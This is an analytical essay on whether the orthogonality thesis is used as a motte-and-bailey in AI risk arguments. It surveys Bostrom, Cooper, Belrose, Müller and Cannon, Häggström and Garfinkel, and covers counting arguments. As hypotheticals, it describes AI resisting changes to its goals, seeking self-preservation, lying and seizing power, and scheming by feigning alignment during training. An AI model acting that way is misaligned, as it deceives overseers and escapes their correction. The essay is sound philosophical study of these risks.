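# Is the orthogonality thesis used as a motte-and-bailey in arguments for AI risk?

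## What are the orthogonality thesis and a motte-and-bailey argument?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that how intelligent a mind is does not determine what it wants. A very capable machine could be kind, cruel, or interested only in paperclips. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in 2012, and it has since become a common premise in arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might escape human control and do enormous harm, even causing human extinction. Some critics think the people who make these arguments use the thesis in a "motte-and-bailey", a trick in which someone relies on a bold claim but falls back on a modest one when a critic objects. Whether that criticism is fair depends on what the two terms mean, and people use both loosely.

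### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (2012) defines the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He then restates it as the claim that, in principle, an agent with almost any degree of intelligence could have almost any final goal.

"Intelligence" here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever those ends are. Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than this. He illustrates the difference with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational.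 Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan flawlessly around his indifference, which is all that intelligence in this sense requires.

Bostrom treats morality the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them feels moved to act on them, a machine might be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. This reply depends heavily on the narrow definition of intelligence, and the thesis would be much harder to defend if "intelligence" included moral insight. Bostrom chooses the narrow definition because people who worry about powerful machines want to know what those machines would do, and a machine that falls short of some richer ideal of reason could still be very good at achieving its goals.

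A "final goal" is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. Filing a tax return, to use Bostrom's example, is an instrumental goal for most people, who do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of things they care about. The orthogonality thesis covers only final goals. Bostrom argues nearly the opposite about instrumental goals. Under his instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as their own survival.

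The thesis can be pictured as a graph with intelligence along the bottom and final goals up the side, where each point combines a level of intelligence with a goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, so one can move along either axis without moving along the other. Under the thesis, almost every point on the graph represents a possible agent. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

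The graph is only a rough aid. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (Cooper, 2022) points out that goals have no natural order, so it is unclear what the vertical axis would measure. More important for the dispute, the graph shows which agents are possible, not which ones get built. Every point on it could be possible even if every machine anyone ever builds falls in one corner.

### The paperclip maximiser

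The best-known illustration of the thesis was published before the thesis had a name. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. By superintelligence, he means an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field.

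In Bostrom's story, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goal system, and the machine starts turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It need not hate anyone or misunderstand what people want. Knowing that its makers are horrified would help it predict what they will do next, but would not give it a reason to stop.

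The 2003 paper calls a machine with such an arbitrary goal "perfectly possible" and presents the programmers' blunder as one way things could go wrong. It gives no probability for the paperclip story. The 2012 paper adds two more examples, a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi forever.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

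People who invoke the orthogonality thesis may have any of these in mind:

- The possibility claim: highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal can exist, so intelligence does not guarantee benevolence.
- The likelihood claim: the advanced AI that people actually build has a substantial chance of having goals that conflict with human interests.
- The independence claim: knowing how intelligent an agent is tells you almost nothing about its goals.

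Bostrom's definition is a version of the possibility claim, since it describes what "could in principle" be true of "possible agents". One well-described example of a brilliant agent with a monstrous goal is enough to show that intelligence does not guarantee benevolence, even if nobody ever builds that agent. The likelihood claim is about real engineering, so assessing it requires knowing something about who builds AI, what methods they use, and how often those methods produce unintended goals.

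The independence claim is much stronger than the possibility claim, though the two sound similar. A person of almost any height could in principle play professional basketball, and a few short men have, but height still strongly predicts who does. Likewise, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could be possible even if intelligence and decent goals usually occur together, perhaps because the methods that produce one tend to produce the other.

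The three claims can't be ranked from weak to strong with independence as the strongest, because the independence claim does not imply the likelihood claim. Suppose every AI developer reliably gave their systems harmless goals, however intelligent the systems were. Knowing a system's intelligence wouldn't help you predict its goals, so the independence claim would be true, but there would be no danger. Getting from independence to danger requires a further premise, for instance that harmless goals are a tiny fraction of all the goals a machine could have and that developers are in effect picking at random from all of them. The likelihood claim does not imply the independence claim either. If greater intelligence tended to bring worse goals, the likelihood claim could be true while the independence claim was false.

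Critics complain that people who argue for AI risk defend the possibility claim, then assume the likelihood claim, the independence claim or both without defending them. Cooper calls the possibility claim the motte, the likelihood claim the "inner bailey" and the independence claim the "outer bailey".

### Shackel's castle

The term "motte-and-bailey", as a name for a kind of argument, comes from the philosopher Nicholas Shackel's *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), an attack on postmodernist writing. In a medieval motte-and-bailey castle, the bailey was an area of land surrounded by a ditch or some other barrier. The motte was a stone tower on a mound, "dark and dank", where nobody lived by choice. The ditch could keep out a handful of attackers, but when a large force came, the defenders retreated to the tower until the attackers gave up. They then moved back out to the land,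 which was the only reason for having the tower.

In a debate, the bailey is a position that its proponents want to hold but can defend only weakly, and the motte is one that they can defend easily but don't much care about. Shackel's simplest example is *The Social Construction of Reality*, a book by the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann. The title suggests something startling, but early in the text they explain that they mean the social construction of belief, which hardly anyone would dispute.

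Another of Shackel's examples is the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who made striking pronouncements about truth and power but redefined "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel replaces "truth" with this definition in each pronouncement, and the results are rather mundane observations about institutions.

The same test applies to Bostrom, who also gives an everyday word a technical meaning. Replacing "intelligence" in the thesis with "skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends" still leaves a substantial claim about what powerful machines could be like. So the narrow definition does not by itself make the thesis a motte-and-bailey. If the thesis is used as one, the shift must be between claiming that something is possible and claiming that it is likely.

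The blogger Scott Alexander brought Shackel's term to a wide audience. *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (Alexander, 2014) includes an example related to AI risk. Some people are certain that a technological "singularity" is coming. When challenged, they say they only mean that technology will become too strange to imagine, which is hard to deny. The rest of the time, they use the word to mean an explosive growth of machine intelligence, a specific scenario that needs far more evidence.

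### Why Shackel calls it a doctrine

Most people now call the motte-and-bailey a fallacy, but Shackel has objected to this. Academics usually understand a fallacy as a type of bad argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* starts from the working definition of an argument that seems better than it is. A doctrine is a belief or body of beliefs and contains no inference, so it cannot be an invalid inference. But a motte-and-bailey doctrine gives its adherents many opportunities to argue badly. The crudest way is to reason "motte, therefore bailey", offering the grounds for the modest claim as if they were grounds for the bold one. In the case of AI, this would mean arguing that because a superintelligence with alien goals is possible, we will probably build one.

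This distinction affects who can be accused of a fallacy. A fallacy is a bad argument that someone makes, so if one person asserts the bold claim and another defends the modest one, neither has committed a fallacy. Shackel thinks both are still open to criticism if they profess the same doctrine, because defending the modest claim helps shield the bold one from criticism.

### Equivocation and straw men

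A motte-and-bailey is closely related to equivocation, in which a word or phrase changes meaning within a single argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that the end of life is death, happiness is the end of life, and so death is happiness. Here "the end of life" first means the moment when life stops and then means life's purpose. A motte-and-bailey can also rely on ambiguity. Shackel calls the simplest kind a "Troll's Truism", a mildly ambiguous sentence that is trivially true on one reading and excitingly false on another. But a motte-and-bailey doesn't require ambiguity, because someone can state two different claims clearly on different days and defend only the easier one. The orthogonality dispute may involve both kinds, since "orthogonal" can suggest "free to vary" to one reader and "uncorrelated" to another.

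In a straw man, a critic replaces an opponent's claim with one that is easier to attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who responds to the claim that industrialisation causes global warming by refuting the claim that it causes all of humanity's ills. In a motte-and-bailey, the defender replaces their own claim with one that is easier to defend.

Alexander describes the "weak man", a subtler relative of the straw man that matters more here. A critic who uses it attacks a foolish, unrepresentative view that someone really holds, then treats the whole camp as refuted. Alexander regards this as the exact mirror image of the motte-and-bailey, and notes that two people who know both terms can accuse each other indefinitely. In a debate about AI, the critic might quote a careless forum comment that superintelligence is bound to be hostile, the defender might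 point to the modest definition in Bostrom's paper, and each would think the other was cheating. Alexander advises dropping the contested label and arguing about the specific claim, which is why this report uses separate names for the claims about possibility, likelihood and independence.

### What a fair charge has to show

Shackel offers no checklist. But the castle image and the contrasts with neighbouring errors suggest four conditions that a fair accusation should meet.

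1. The arguer asserts the stronger claim or relies on it. Reliance is enough. If someone concludes that AI will probably be a catastrophe, and the only premise about its goals is that bad ones are possible, the likelihood claim is doing the work whether or not anyone has written it down.
2. Under challenge, the arguer retreats to the weaker claim.
3. The same arguer, or the same text, does both.
4. The arguer gives no separate support for the stronger claim.

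A motte-and-bailey argument requires a retreat to a weaker claim, so someone who keeps openly defending the bailey is not making one, even if they are badly wrong. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states its most extreme claim in its title. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the suspicion that readers who accept that claim will then find that it comes with further commitments. The post's author finds the worry reasonable, but thinks MIRI has mostly been open about those commitments, including a willingness to go to war over illegal data centres.

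Requiring a single arguer or text is stricter than Shackel's own view, but it is useful because a large debate can look evasive even when nobody in it changes position. Another forum post, *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation*, describes a hypothetical thread in which three people argue for a bold claim, four others argue for a modest one, and several more defend slight variants of each. A critic who answers them all will feel that the opposing claim keeps changing, although each participant has been consistent. One can still criticize a community for using one name for two claims, and the orthogonality thesis is an obvious candidate for that criticism. But this is a milder criticism than an accusation of evasion, and it does not show that Bostrom or any other individual did anything wrong.

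The condition about separate support follows from the crude inference "motte, therefore bailey". An arguer who gives independent reasons for expecting bad goals, such as how developers train AI systems, no longer relies on the possibility claim to support that expectation. Those reasons may be poor, but then the right response is to criticize them rather than call the argument a motte-and-bailey.

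The same conditions apply to Bostrom's papers, the researcher Stuart Armstrong's later defence of the thesis, Yudkowsky's writings, and popular books and videos. A text that does not meet all of them may be sloppy or mistaken without being a motte-and-bailey.

Even a charge that meets all four doesn't settle whether advanced AI is dangerous. Someone who concludes that it will probably rain tomorrow because it could rain has reasoned badly, but it may still rain. Shackel calls the diagnosis of a motte-and-bailey doctrine "invariably fatal", which seems too strong unless the bold claim has no other support. If the charge is right, the possibility claim supports the likelihood claim much less than some people have supposed, and anyone estimating how likely dangerous goals are has to look at the other evidence.

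## What exactly do the critics allege?

Critics of the orthogonality thesis make several easily confused complaints, only some of which amount to a motte-and-bailey charge. Sasha Cooper's *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes that charge in the most detail. Cooper wrote it for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Cooper feared that if they mistook a weak claim for a strong one, they would overestimate the chance of hostile AI and neglect other causes.

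### Cooper's two baileys

Several conversations prompted the post. When Cooper expressed doubt about the size of the risk from AI, other effective altruists answered with Bostrom's picture of intelligence and goals as orthogonal axes on a graph. That picture doesn't show how probable dangerous AI is, so Cooper inferred that the people citing it took it to mean something stronger.

Of the two stronger claims, Cooper finds the likelihood claim (the "inner bailey") plausible, though still in need of its own evidence. Cooper considers the independence claim (the "outer bailey") harder to defend, and thinks it leads people who picture a future AI as a random draw from all possible goals to conclude that disaster is almost certain.

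To show that the likelihood claim is still open, Cooper lists nine scenarios in which intelligence and goals would be closely related. For example, nearly all developers want AI that is compatible with human life, and building it may prove about as easy as building any other kind. Or a machine might be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring something like a real sense of social responsibility. Cooper takes no position on how likely these scenarios are.

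Cooper argues that even the motte is ambiguous. It could mean that we know of no law tying intelligence to particular goals, which hardly needs an argument, or that no such law exists, which could be wrong. The law of gravity, for example, would have seemed wildly improbable to anyone who guessed it long before its discovery. This is a fair point about certainty, but it gives no reason to expect anyone to find such a law.

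Cooper also blames the name. On a question-and-answer site for statisticians, Cooper found two discussions of the word "orthogonal" in which the most popular comments took it to mean "not correlated". Someone who hears the name before reading the definition could easily think the thesis is the independence claim. Cooper ran two small polls on what readers thought the thesis meant, and the results conflicted. Cooper advises using the term sparingly, if at all.

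Cooper is mostly criticizing how a community talks. Cooper says that neither Bostrom's paper nor Armstrong's seems intended to mislead, and does not show any one person moving from a bold claim to a modest one and back. In the comments, a reader who knew the public case for AI safety well said they had never seen anyone rest it on the orthogonality thesis alone. Another replied that they had thought the thesis was the main reason researchers were concerned until they read the post, so at least one reader had the confusion Cooper describes.

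### Belrose's trilemma

Nora Belrose, who has led interpretability research (the study of what happens inside AI models) at the research group EleutherAI, makes the broader criticism that the orthogonality thesis is trivial, false or unintelligible, depending on how one reads it. The philosopher and social psychologist Lance Bush, who discussed the thesis with Belrose in a video, makes the same three-part criticism of moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts.

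On this view, the thesis is trivial if it only means that every combination of intelligence and goals is logically possible, because that is consistent with almost any probability of disaster. Belrose suspects that a writer arguing for AI risk would have little reason to mention such a weak claim except to draw a conclusion about probability from it, and reads Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as doing that. That reading needs to be checked against the book's text, and a weak claim can still be useful.

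Belrose argues that the thesis is false if it is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals will occur, for instance that the two will be uncorrelated in the systems people build. Belrose's reason is that modern AI systems learn from data, and the knowledge and skills they pick up are not neutral between goals. Some goals are much harder to instil than others because suitable training data is scarce. A language model also gets its abilities from human writing, which is full of human values and concepts, so it tends to learn about both together.

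Belrose's opponents raised two objections to this. One was that scarce data might make a machine worse at pursuing a goal without stopping it from trying. The other was that AlphaZero, which taught itself to play board games at a superhuman level, used no human data. AlphaZero shows that a capable system can do without human data, at least in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner. But Belrose's claim is about what usually happens, so one exception does little to weaken it. Some defenders of the thesis agree that the independence claim is false for AI that emerges from training and competition, but they deny that the thesis ever implied otherwise.

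"Unintelligible" is the least familiar part of the trilemma. In forum comments, Belrose describes goals as somewhat useful fictions for predicting how a system will behave in a particular domain, and thinks it is a mistake to take them too literally. The opposing view, "goal realism", is that a goal is a definite thing inside the system, distinct from its behaviour. If goal realism is wrong, it is not obvious what it means for a superintelligence to have an arbitrary final goal that stays fixed in every situation.

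Belrose uses this point only as a supporting argument in a related dispute about whether AI systems will scheme against their makers. Belrose mainly argues against the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when nobody has a reason to favour one over another. Belrose also argues against goal realism, to answer readers who think some version of that principle can still be defended.

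Doubts about goal realism do not seem to make the whole thesis unintelligible, because it can be restated without mentioning goals, as the claim that for almost any outcome, there could be a system that is extremely good at bringing it about. We understand what it means for one chess program to play to win and another, equally skilful, to play to lose. But the restated thesis is still only about what is possible, so Belrose could reply that it is trivial.

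### From the trilemma to an accusation

The trilemma sorts the possible readings of a sentence. It becomes a motte-and-bailey charge only if someone defends the trivial reading while relying on the false one. Belrose has also accused people of doing this, writing in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that they argue for bare logical possibility and then act as if they had proved that intelligence and goals will be uncorrelated in real systems.

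The exchange that followed shows how easily the accusation can be misapplied. A commenter denied that the thesis was a motte-and-bailey and asked why anyone should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space of goals without a specific reason. Someone else replied that this was itself a motte-and-bailey, because Bostrom had written about what an artificial mind *need not* care about, and the commenter was talking about what it was likely to care about.

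The commenter had moved beyond Bostrom's definition. But they defended the likelihood claim openly, arguing that humans and other animals got their values from particular evolutionary pressures that will not apply to AI training. They did not retreat to the possibility claim when challenged.

### The comparison with natural selection

A commenter on LessWrong replied to Belrose that the same trilemma would "refute" natural selection. "What survives, survives" is trivial, and the theory only becomes interesting once it includes mutation. A hostile critic could therefore call the tautology the motte and the full theory the bailey, but nobody would consider this a good argument against evolution. The commenter thought that the orthogonality thesis likewise needs a second premise, that most arbitrarily selected goals are bad. Together, the two are a reason not to build a superintelligence with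 random goals and hope that it becomes good as it gets smarter.

The analogy is a good reply to the claim that one trivial premise makes a whole argument trivial, but a weaker one to the motte-and-bailey charge. Biologists base their conclusion that species evolve on evidence that offspring vary, that some of this variation is heritable, and that some variants leave more descendants than others, not on the tautology that survivors survive.

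The equivalent evidence for AI would be about how training gives a system its goals. The premise that most arbitrary goals are bad isn't evidence of that kind, because developers may not be choosing goals arbitrarily. The commenter partly conceded this by warning only against *random* goals and adding that anyone who could reliably specify good ones wouldn't need to worry about the thesis. They also said that, as far as they knew, nobody could do this yet. The commenter's actual disagreement with Belrose is over this substantive claim about engineering.

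### Complaints about stable goals and separate parts

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, posted on LessWrong in April 2026, objects to a different step. It accepts "logical orthogonality", the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but rejects "empirical orthogonality", the claim that an arbitrary, silly goal could plausibly survive realistic training, competition and self-improvement. It argues that the paperclip story fairly illustrates the first claim but also leads readers to assume the second.

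One critic argues that keeping a silly goal would put a machine at a disadvantage. A paperclip maximiser would have to hold on to the everyday concept of a paperclip while its understanding of physics changed completely. It would also have to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, while competing with machines that pursue capability for its own sake. The critic's most serious worry about this argument is that one machine might win so quickly that no rival is left to exploit this disadvantage.

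Even if the argument succeeds, it does not refute the likelihood claim. The author expects the winning machines to value greater intelligence above all and says they may be completely indifferent to whether humans survive, which would not much reassure someone worried about extinction. The author criticizes a claim about how long a particular kind of goal lasts, whereas Cooper and Belrose criticize an estimate of how likely bad goals are in the first place.

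Other critics think the thesis is false. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The forum post *orthogonality is expensive* describes the thesis as the view that an AI's goals and its core intelligence can be "cleanly factored apart". A reader objected that the thesis, as they knew it, was that for any goal, there exists a possible AI that would try to carry it out.

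The reader's objection applies to both works. A machine with a bizarre goal could exist even if its goals and intelligence were thoroughly entangled, and even if such machines were very hard to build. These critics' arguments count against the independence claim, and perhaps the likelihood claim, but not against Bostrom's definition. They also don't accuse anyone of switching between claims.

A critic can also point out a gap between two claims without accusing anyone of evasion. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) does this for Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. It concludes that the argument for expecting dangerous power-seeking by AI needs a strong version of the thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes a strong enough version. Cooper's criticism of the orthogonality thesis has the same structure, and it would still apply if nobody had retreated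 from one claim to another.

### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, allege a quite different slide. The two philosophers reduce the standard case for AI risk to a short argument:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
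3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the whole range of human cognitive abilities at a higher level. In the second it means what they call instrumental intelligence, which is Bostrom's narrower sense. The conclusion does not follow if the meaning changes, so they try using each meaning in both premises.

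If both premises are about general intelligence, then a machine that far exceeds humans in virtually every domain should be able to reflect on its goals and sometimes revise them for ethical reasons, as humans can. Müller and Cannon conclude that the second premise would then need substantial new arguments.

Now suppose both are about instrumental intelligence. A program that is superhuman at Go has plenty of this, but it threatens nobody because it never considers anything beyond the board. It becomes dangerous only if it can reason about the world outside the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. But a machine that can reason this broadly seems to have general intelligence. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

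They also consider rescuing the argument with an extra premise, such as the claim that no goal is better than any other, or that a machine could have moral insight but no motive to act on it. They think either premise would need its own defence. They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument of this kind for existential risk. They acknowledge that they may have missed something, and that badly designed instrumental AI could still do great damage.

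### Understanding a moral claim without caring about it

In a long LessWrong discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, the main reply was that the orthogonality thesis places no limit on what a machine can think about. A Go-playing superintelligence could understand every ethical argument ever written and predict which ones people would accept, without any of them giving it a reason to stop playing Go.

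One commenter illustrated this with a story. In it, you are trapped in a simulation where everyone you meet is an unconscious character, and all the real people will be tortured forever unless white wins a particular game of Go. You would bribe, lie and seize power to make white win. You would understand what a promise was, but you would not care for its own sake about keeping one to an unconscious character. The commenter thought that a machine could have the same attitude to real people, without any false beliefs about them, because it cared only about Go.

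The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives a fuller version of the reply. He argues that instrumental intelligence is all that either premise needs. A paperclip maximiser wondering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would need some standard for comparing the two goals. Since it would not yet have changed its goal, it would compare them by how many paperclips would result, and so would nearly always keep the goal it has. It might switch to protect its paperclips if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy them unless it did.

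Häggström admits some circularity here, because the example assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal like maximising paperclips. The assumption would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them compelled the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but does not claim to have ruled this out.

I think the reply still leaves Müller and Cannon with a serious problem. They show that a general intelligence would probably be able to revise its goals, but to refute the second premise, they would need to show that every such intelligence must revise the bad ones. It isn't enough that humans sometimes do so, especially since intelligent people who reflect on their goals still end up with very different ones, some of them monstrous.

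### Why this is not a motte-and-bailey charge

Müller and Cannon allege an equivocation between two premises of the standard argument. Proponents assert both premises at once, so the alleged fault doesn't involve retreating from one claim to another. The objection also isn't about the difference between "possible" and "likely". If it succeeded, it would undermine the second premise even as a claim about what highly intelligent machines could be like, which Cooper and Belrose regard as easy to defend.

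The two complaints also need different answers. Settling on one meaning of "intelligence" would answer Müller and Cannon but not Cooper, who uses Bostrom's instrumental definition throughout. Good evidence that training tends to produce dangerous goals would answer Cooper, but Müller and Cannon could still ask whether a generally intelligent machine would keep those goals after reflecting on them.

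Häggström's defence shows that much of the case for AI risk remains to be made even once the ambiguity is gone. He takes the conclusion that AI "poses an existential risk" to mean that the probability of catastrophe is above zero, and argues that uncertainty about moral realism cannot reduce it to zero. That is a very low bar, though he stresses that he does not mean the probability is tiny. His own estimate is around 10% over the next hundred years, but he bases it on a separate, book-length case and not on the two premises that Müller and Cannon examined.

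## Why does "possible" not imply "likely"?

Häggström had to argue separately for his 10% because the orthogonality thesis contains no probabilities. The thesis covers every AI system that anyone could in principle build. Judging what is likely also requires estimating which of those systems people will actually build, and with what probability.

Knowing that a system could exist puts almost no limit on how likely developers are to build it. Imagine that only four highly intelligent systems are possible: one makes paperclips, one counts sand, one calculates pi and one helps people. Developers might build the helpful one every time, one time in four, or never, so the chance of an alien goal could be 0%, 75% or 100%. All four systems are possible in each case. The possibility claim rules out only the view that the chance must be zero because no intelligent system could have such a goal.

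Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a reference site that covers AI alignment, notes that a paperclip-making AI and a nice one are both possible designs, but that the thesis implies nothing about which one a human researcher would want to build.

### Garfinkel's cars

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when he took part in this debate, has compared AI to cars. In the version retold by a commenter on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, people could in principle give cars any goals, but this has almost no bearing on what goals cars will actually have. A manufacturer could build a self-driving car that always heads for the nearest lake, but estimating how many passengers will drown requires knowing what manufacturers are trying to build, how often the steering software fails, and what happens when it does.

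The comparison doesn't show that AI is safe. Car makers know a lot about making cars go where drivers want, and AI developers may know much less about giving a system the goals they intend. But that argument relies on evidence about engineering, which bears directly on the likelihood claim.

Garfinkel accepts the orthogonality thesis and thinks the risk is fairly low. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he explained why he no longer found the central argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* very compelling. In a follow-up Q&A with readers, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at between 0.1% and 1%, which he considered more than high enough to justify a lot of work. He did not think the orthogonality or instrumental convergence theses were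 wrong as usually stated, but he thought they were "not nearly sufficient" to establish a high level of risk, and that many presentations had treated them as nearly sufficient.

Häggström's estimate for a similar period is ten to a hundred times higher than Garfinkel's. Both estimates are of the probability of catastrophe, not of an AI having bad goals. But two people who accept the orthogonality thesis could hardly disagree this much if it strongly constrained the probability.

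Garfinkel does reject another claim that is easy to mistake for Bostrom's. This claim, which he calls the "process orthogonality thesis", is that making a system capable is a separate process from giving it goals. If that were true, developers might build a superintelligence first and install its goal at the end, when a mistake would be hardest to correct. Garfinkel thinks that most changes to a system affect both its capabilities and its goals. He allows that the two can sometimes be partly separated. For example, inserting a minus sign into the code of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, might make it try to lose, though it would probably be worse at losing than it was at winning.

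Bostrom's thesis survives this criticism, because it covers finished agents and leaves open how anyone would make them.

### Why independence is not enough

The independence claim doesn't close the gap either, and some numbers show why. Suppose people build 1,000 AI systems, half of them highly intelligent. Here are three ways that alien goals could be distributed among them:

| Case | Highly intelligent systems with alien goals | Other systems with alien goals | Does intelligence help predict goals? |
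|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 500 (2%) | 10 of 500 (2%) | No |
| B | 490 of 500 (98%) | 490 of 500 (98%) | No |
| C | 300 of 500 (60%) | 490 of 500 (98%) | Yes |

Intelligence and goals are uncorrelated in both A and B, so learning that a system is highly intelligent gives no reason to change an estimate of how likely its goals are to be alien. That estimate should match the base rate, the share of all the systems that have alien goals, which is 2% in A and 98% in B.

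Independence means that P(alien | intelligent) = P(alien). This equation doesn't determine either probability, because it holds for any shared value from 0 to 1.

In Case C, more intelligent systems have better goals on average, so the independence claim is false, yet most highly intelligent systems still have alien goals. Critics of the thesis therefore cannot show that AI is safe just by refuting the independence claim. Belrose's argument that language models absorb human values from human writing is relevant to safety because it is evidence for a low base rate of alien goals, which a correlation between intelligence and goals alone would not be.

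The answer also depends on which systems one counts. One commenter on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* imagines picking out the intelligent programs from all 2 to the power 8,000,000 possible one-megabyte programs. The commenter would accept something like the independence claim for that collection. Though pessimistic about AI, they think it much less likely that an AI made by human programmers will have a goal chosen uniformly at random, because programmers do not sample from the space of all programs. Cooper replied that a statistical relationship among merely possible things is hard to make sense of. When people say that age and death are statistically related, they mean among people who actually live and die, not among all possible people.

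Cooper's reply seems a little too strong, because one can calculate proportions in an imaginary collection if its members are well defined. But anyone who uses those proportions as forecasts needs a reason to think that AI development resembles a draw from the collection.

### What a counting argument adds

A counting argument is meant to supply the missing base rate. The argument is that bad goals far outnumber good ones, so an AI's goals will probably be bad. Yudkowsky has made a related argument from the size of the space of possible minds.

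Suppose there are 1,000 types of goal and only one is benign. If every type is equally likely, 99.9% of systems will have alien goals. Now suppose that training makes the benign type *w* times as likely as each of the others. The probability of a benign goal is then

*w* / (*w* + 999).

Suppose there are 999 bad types and one good one. When *w* is 1, all the types are equally likely, and the formula implies that 0.1% of systems are benign. That share rises to 50% when *w* is 999 and to about 90% (9,000/9,999) when *w* is 9,000.

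A preference of 9,000 to 1 is plausible because developers train a system to get results that random settings would almost never produce. Hardly any of the possible settings of a large neural network yield grammatical English, yet training routinely finds ones that do. It is unclear whether training favours benign goals as strongly as it favours competent behaviour. It could even work against them. If training favours simple goals and benign goals are complicated, *w* might be 0.01, and the chance of a benign goal would be about 0.001%, a hundredth of the figure from the simple count.

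So the number of bad goals matters, because the more there are, the more strongly training has to favour good ones. But working out a probability also requires an estimate of how strongly training favours each type.

### The principle of indifference

Someone without such an estimate may fall back on the principle of indifference, which Belrose rejects, and treat all the types as equally likely. The principle gives the right answer for dice and lottery tickets. It also seems modest, since it appears to rely only on one's ignorance.

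However, the answer depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Splitting the paperclip goal into 1,000 goals, each for a different size of paperclip, turns the 1,000 goal types into 1,999 and lowers the chance of the benign one from 0.1% to 0.05%. Splitting the benign goal instead into 1,000 slightly different ways of being kind raises the chance of getting one of them to just over 50%. If the only types are "benign" and "not benign", the chance is exactly 50%. The machines and the training are the same in each case, so the chance changes only because the outcomes are listed differently.

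*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, uses a classic puzzle, Bertrand's paradox, to illustrate the problem. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with all three corners touching the circle. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than a side of the triangle.

- Choose two random points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first point. The chord is longer than a side only if the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The answer is 1/3.
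- Choose a random radius and a random point along it, then draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side only if the point is in the inner half of the radius. The answer is 1/2.
- Choose a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side only if the midpoint lies within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The answer is 1/4.

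Each method treats some set of possibilities as equally likely, and nothing in the question favours one set over the others. The post's author concludes that "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the process that produces the chord. The same would apply to a superintelligence with "random" goals. The author compares choosing how to list the goals to choosing a map projection. Greenland looks almost as big as Africa on a Mercator map only because of how the map flattens the globe.

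Some philosophers try to save the principle of indifference by restricting it. Michael Huemer suggests applying it only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the outcome. If one quantity explains another, a person should be indifferent about the first and work out what follows for the second. Under this restriction, counting an AI system's possible goals might make some sense if its goal were a separate component that explained all its behaviour, like an address typed into a navigation device. It would make much less sense if Belrose is right that goals are only useful fictions, because the habits the system picked up in training would then be more fundamental. Even a separate goal would come from some process, which might heavily favour certain goals.

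### The overfitting parody

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) is the fullest critique of counting arguments. It mainly responds to an argument that the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discusses in a report on "scheming", in which an AI pretends to share its makers' aims while planning to gain power. According to this argument, a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because it would behave well in training as a means to that goal. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

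Belrose and Pope reply with a parody argument that we should expect training to produce an overfitted neural network, meaning one that has memorised its training examples instead of learning a general rule. An overfitted network can do anything on new examples, whereas one that has learned the rule must behave in a specific way, so there are far more networks that overfit than networks that generalise.

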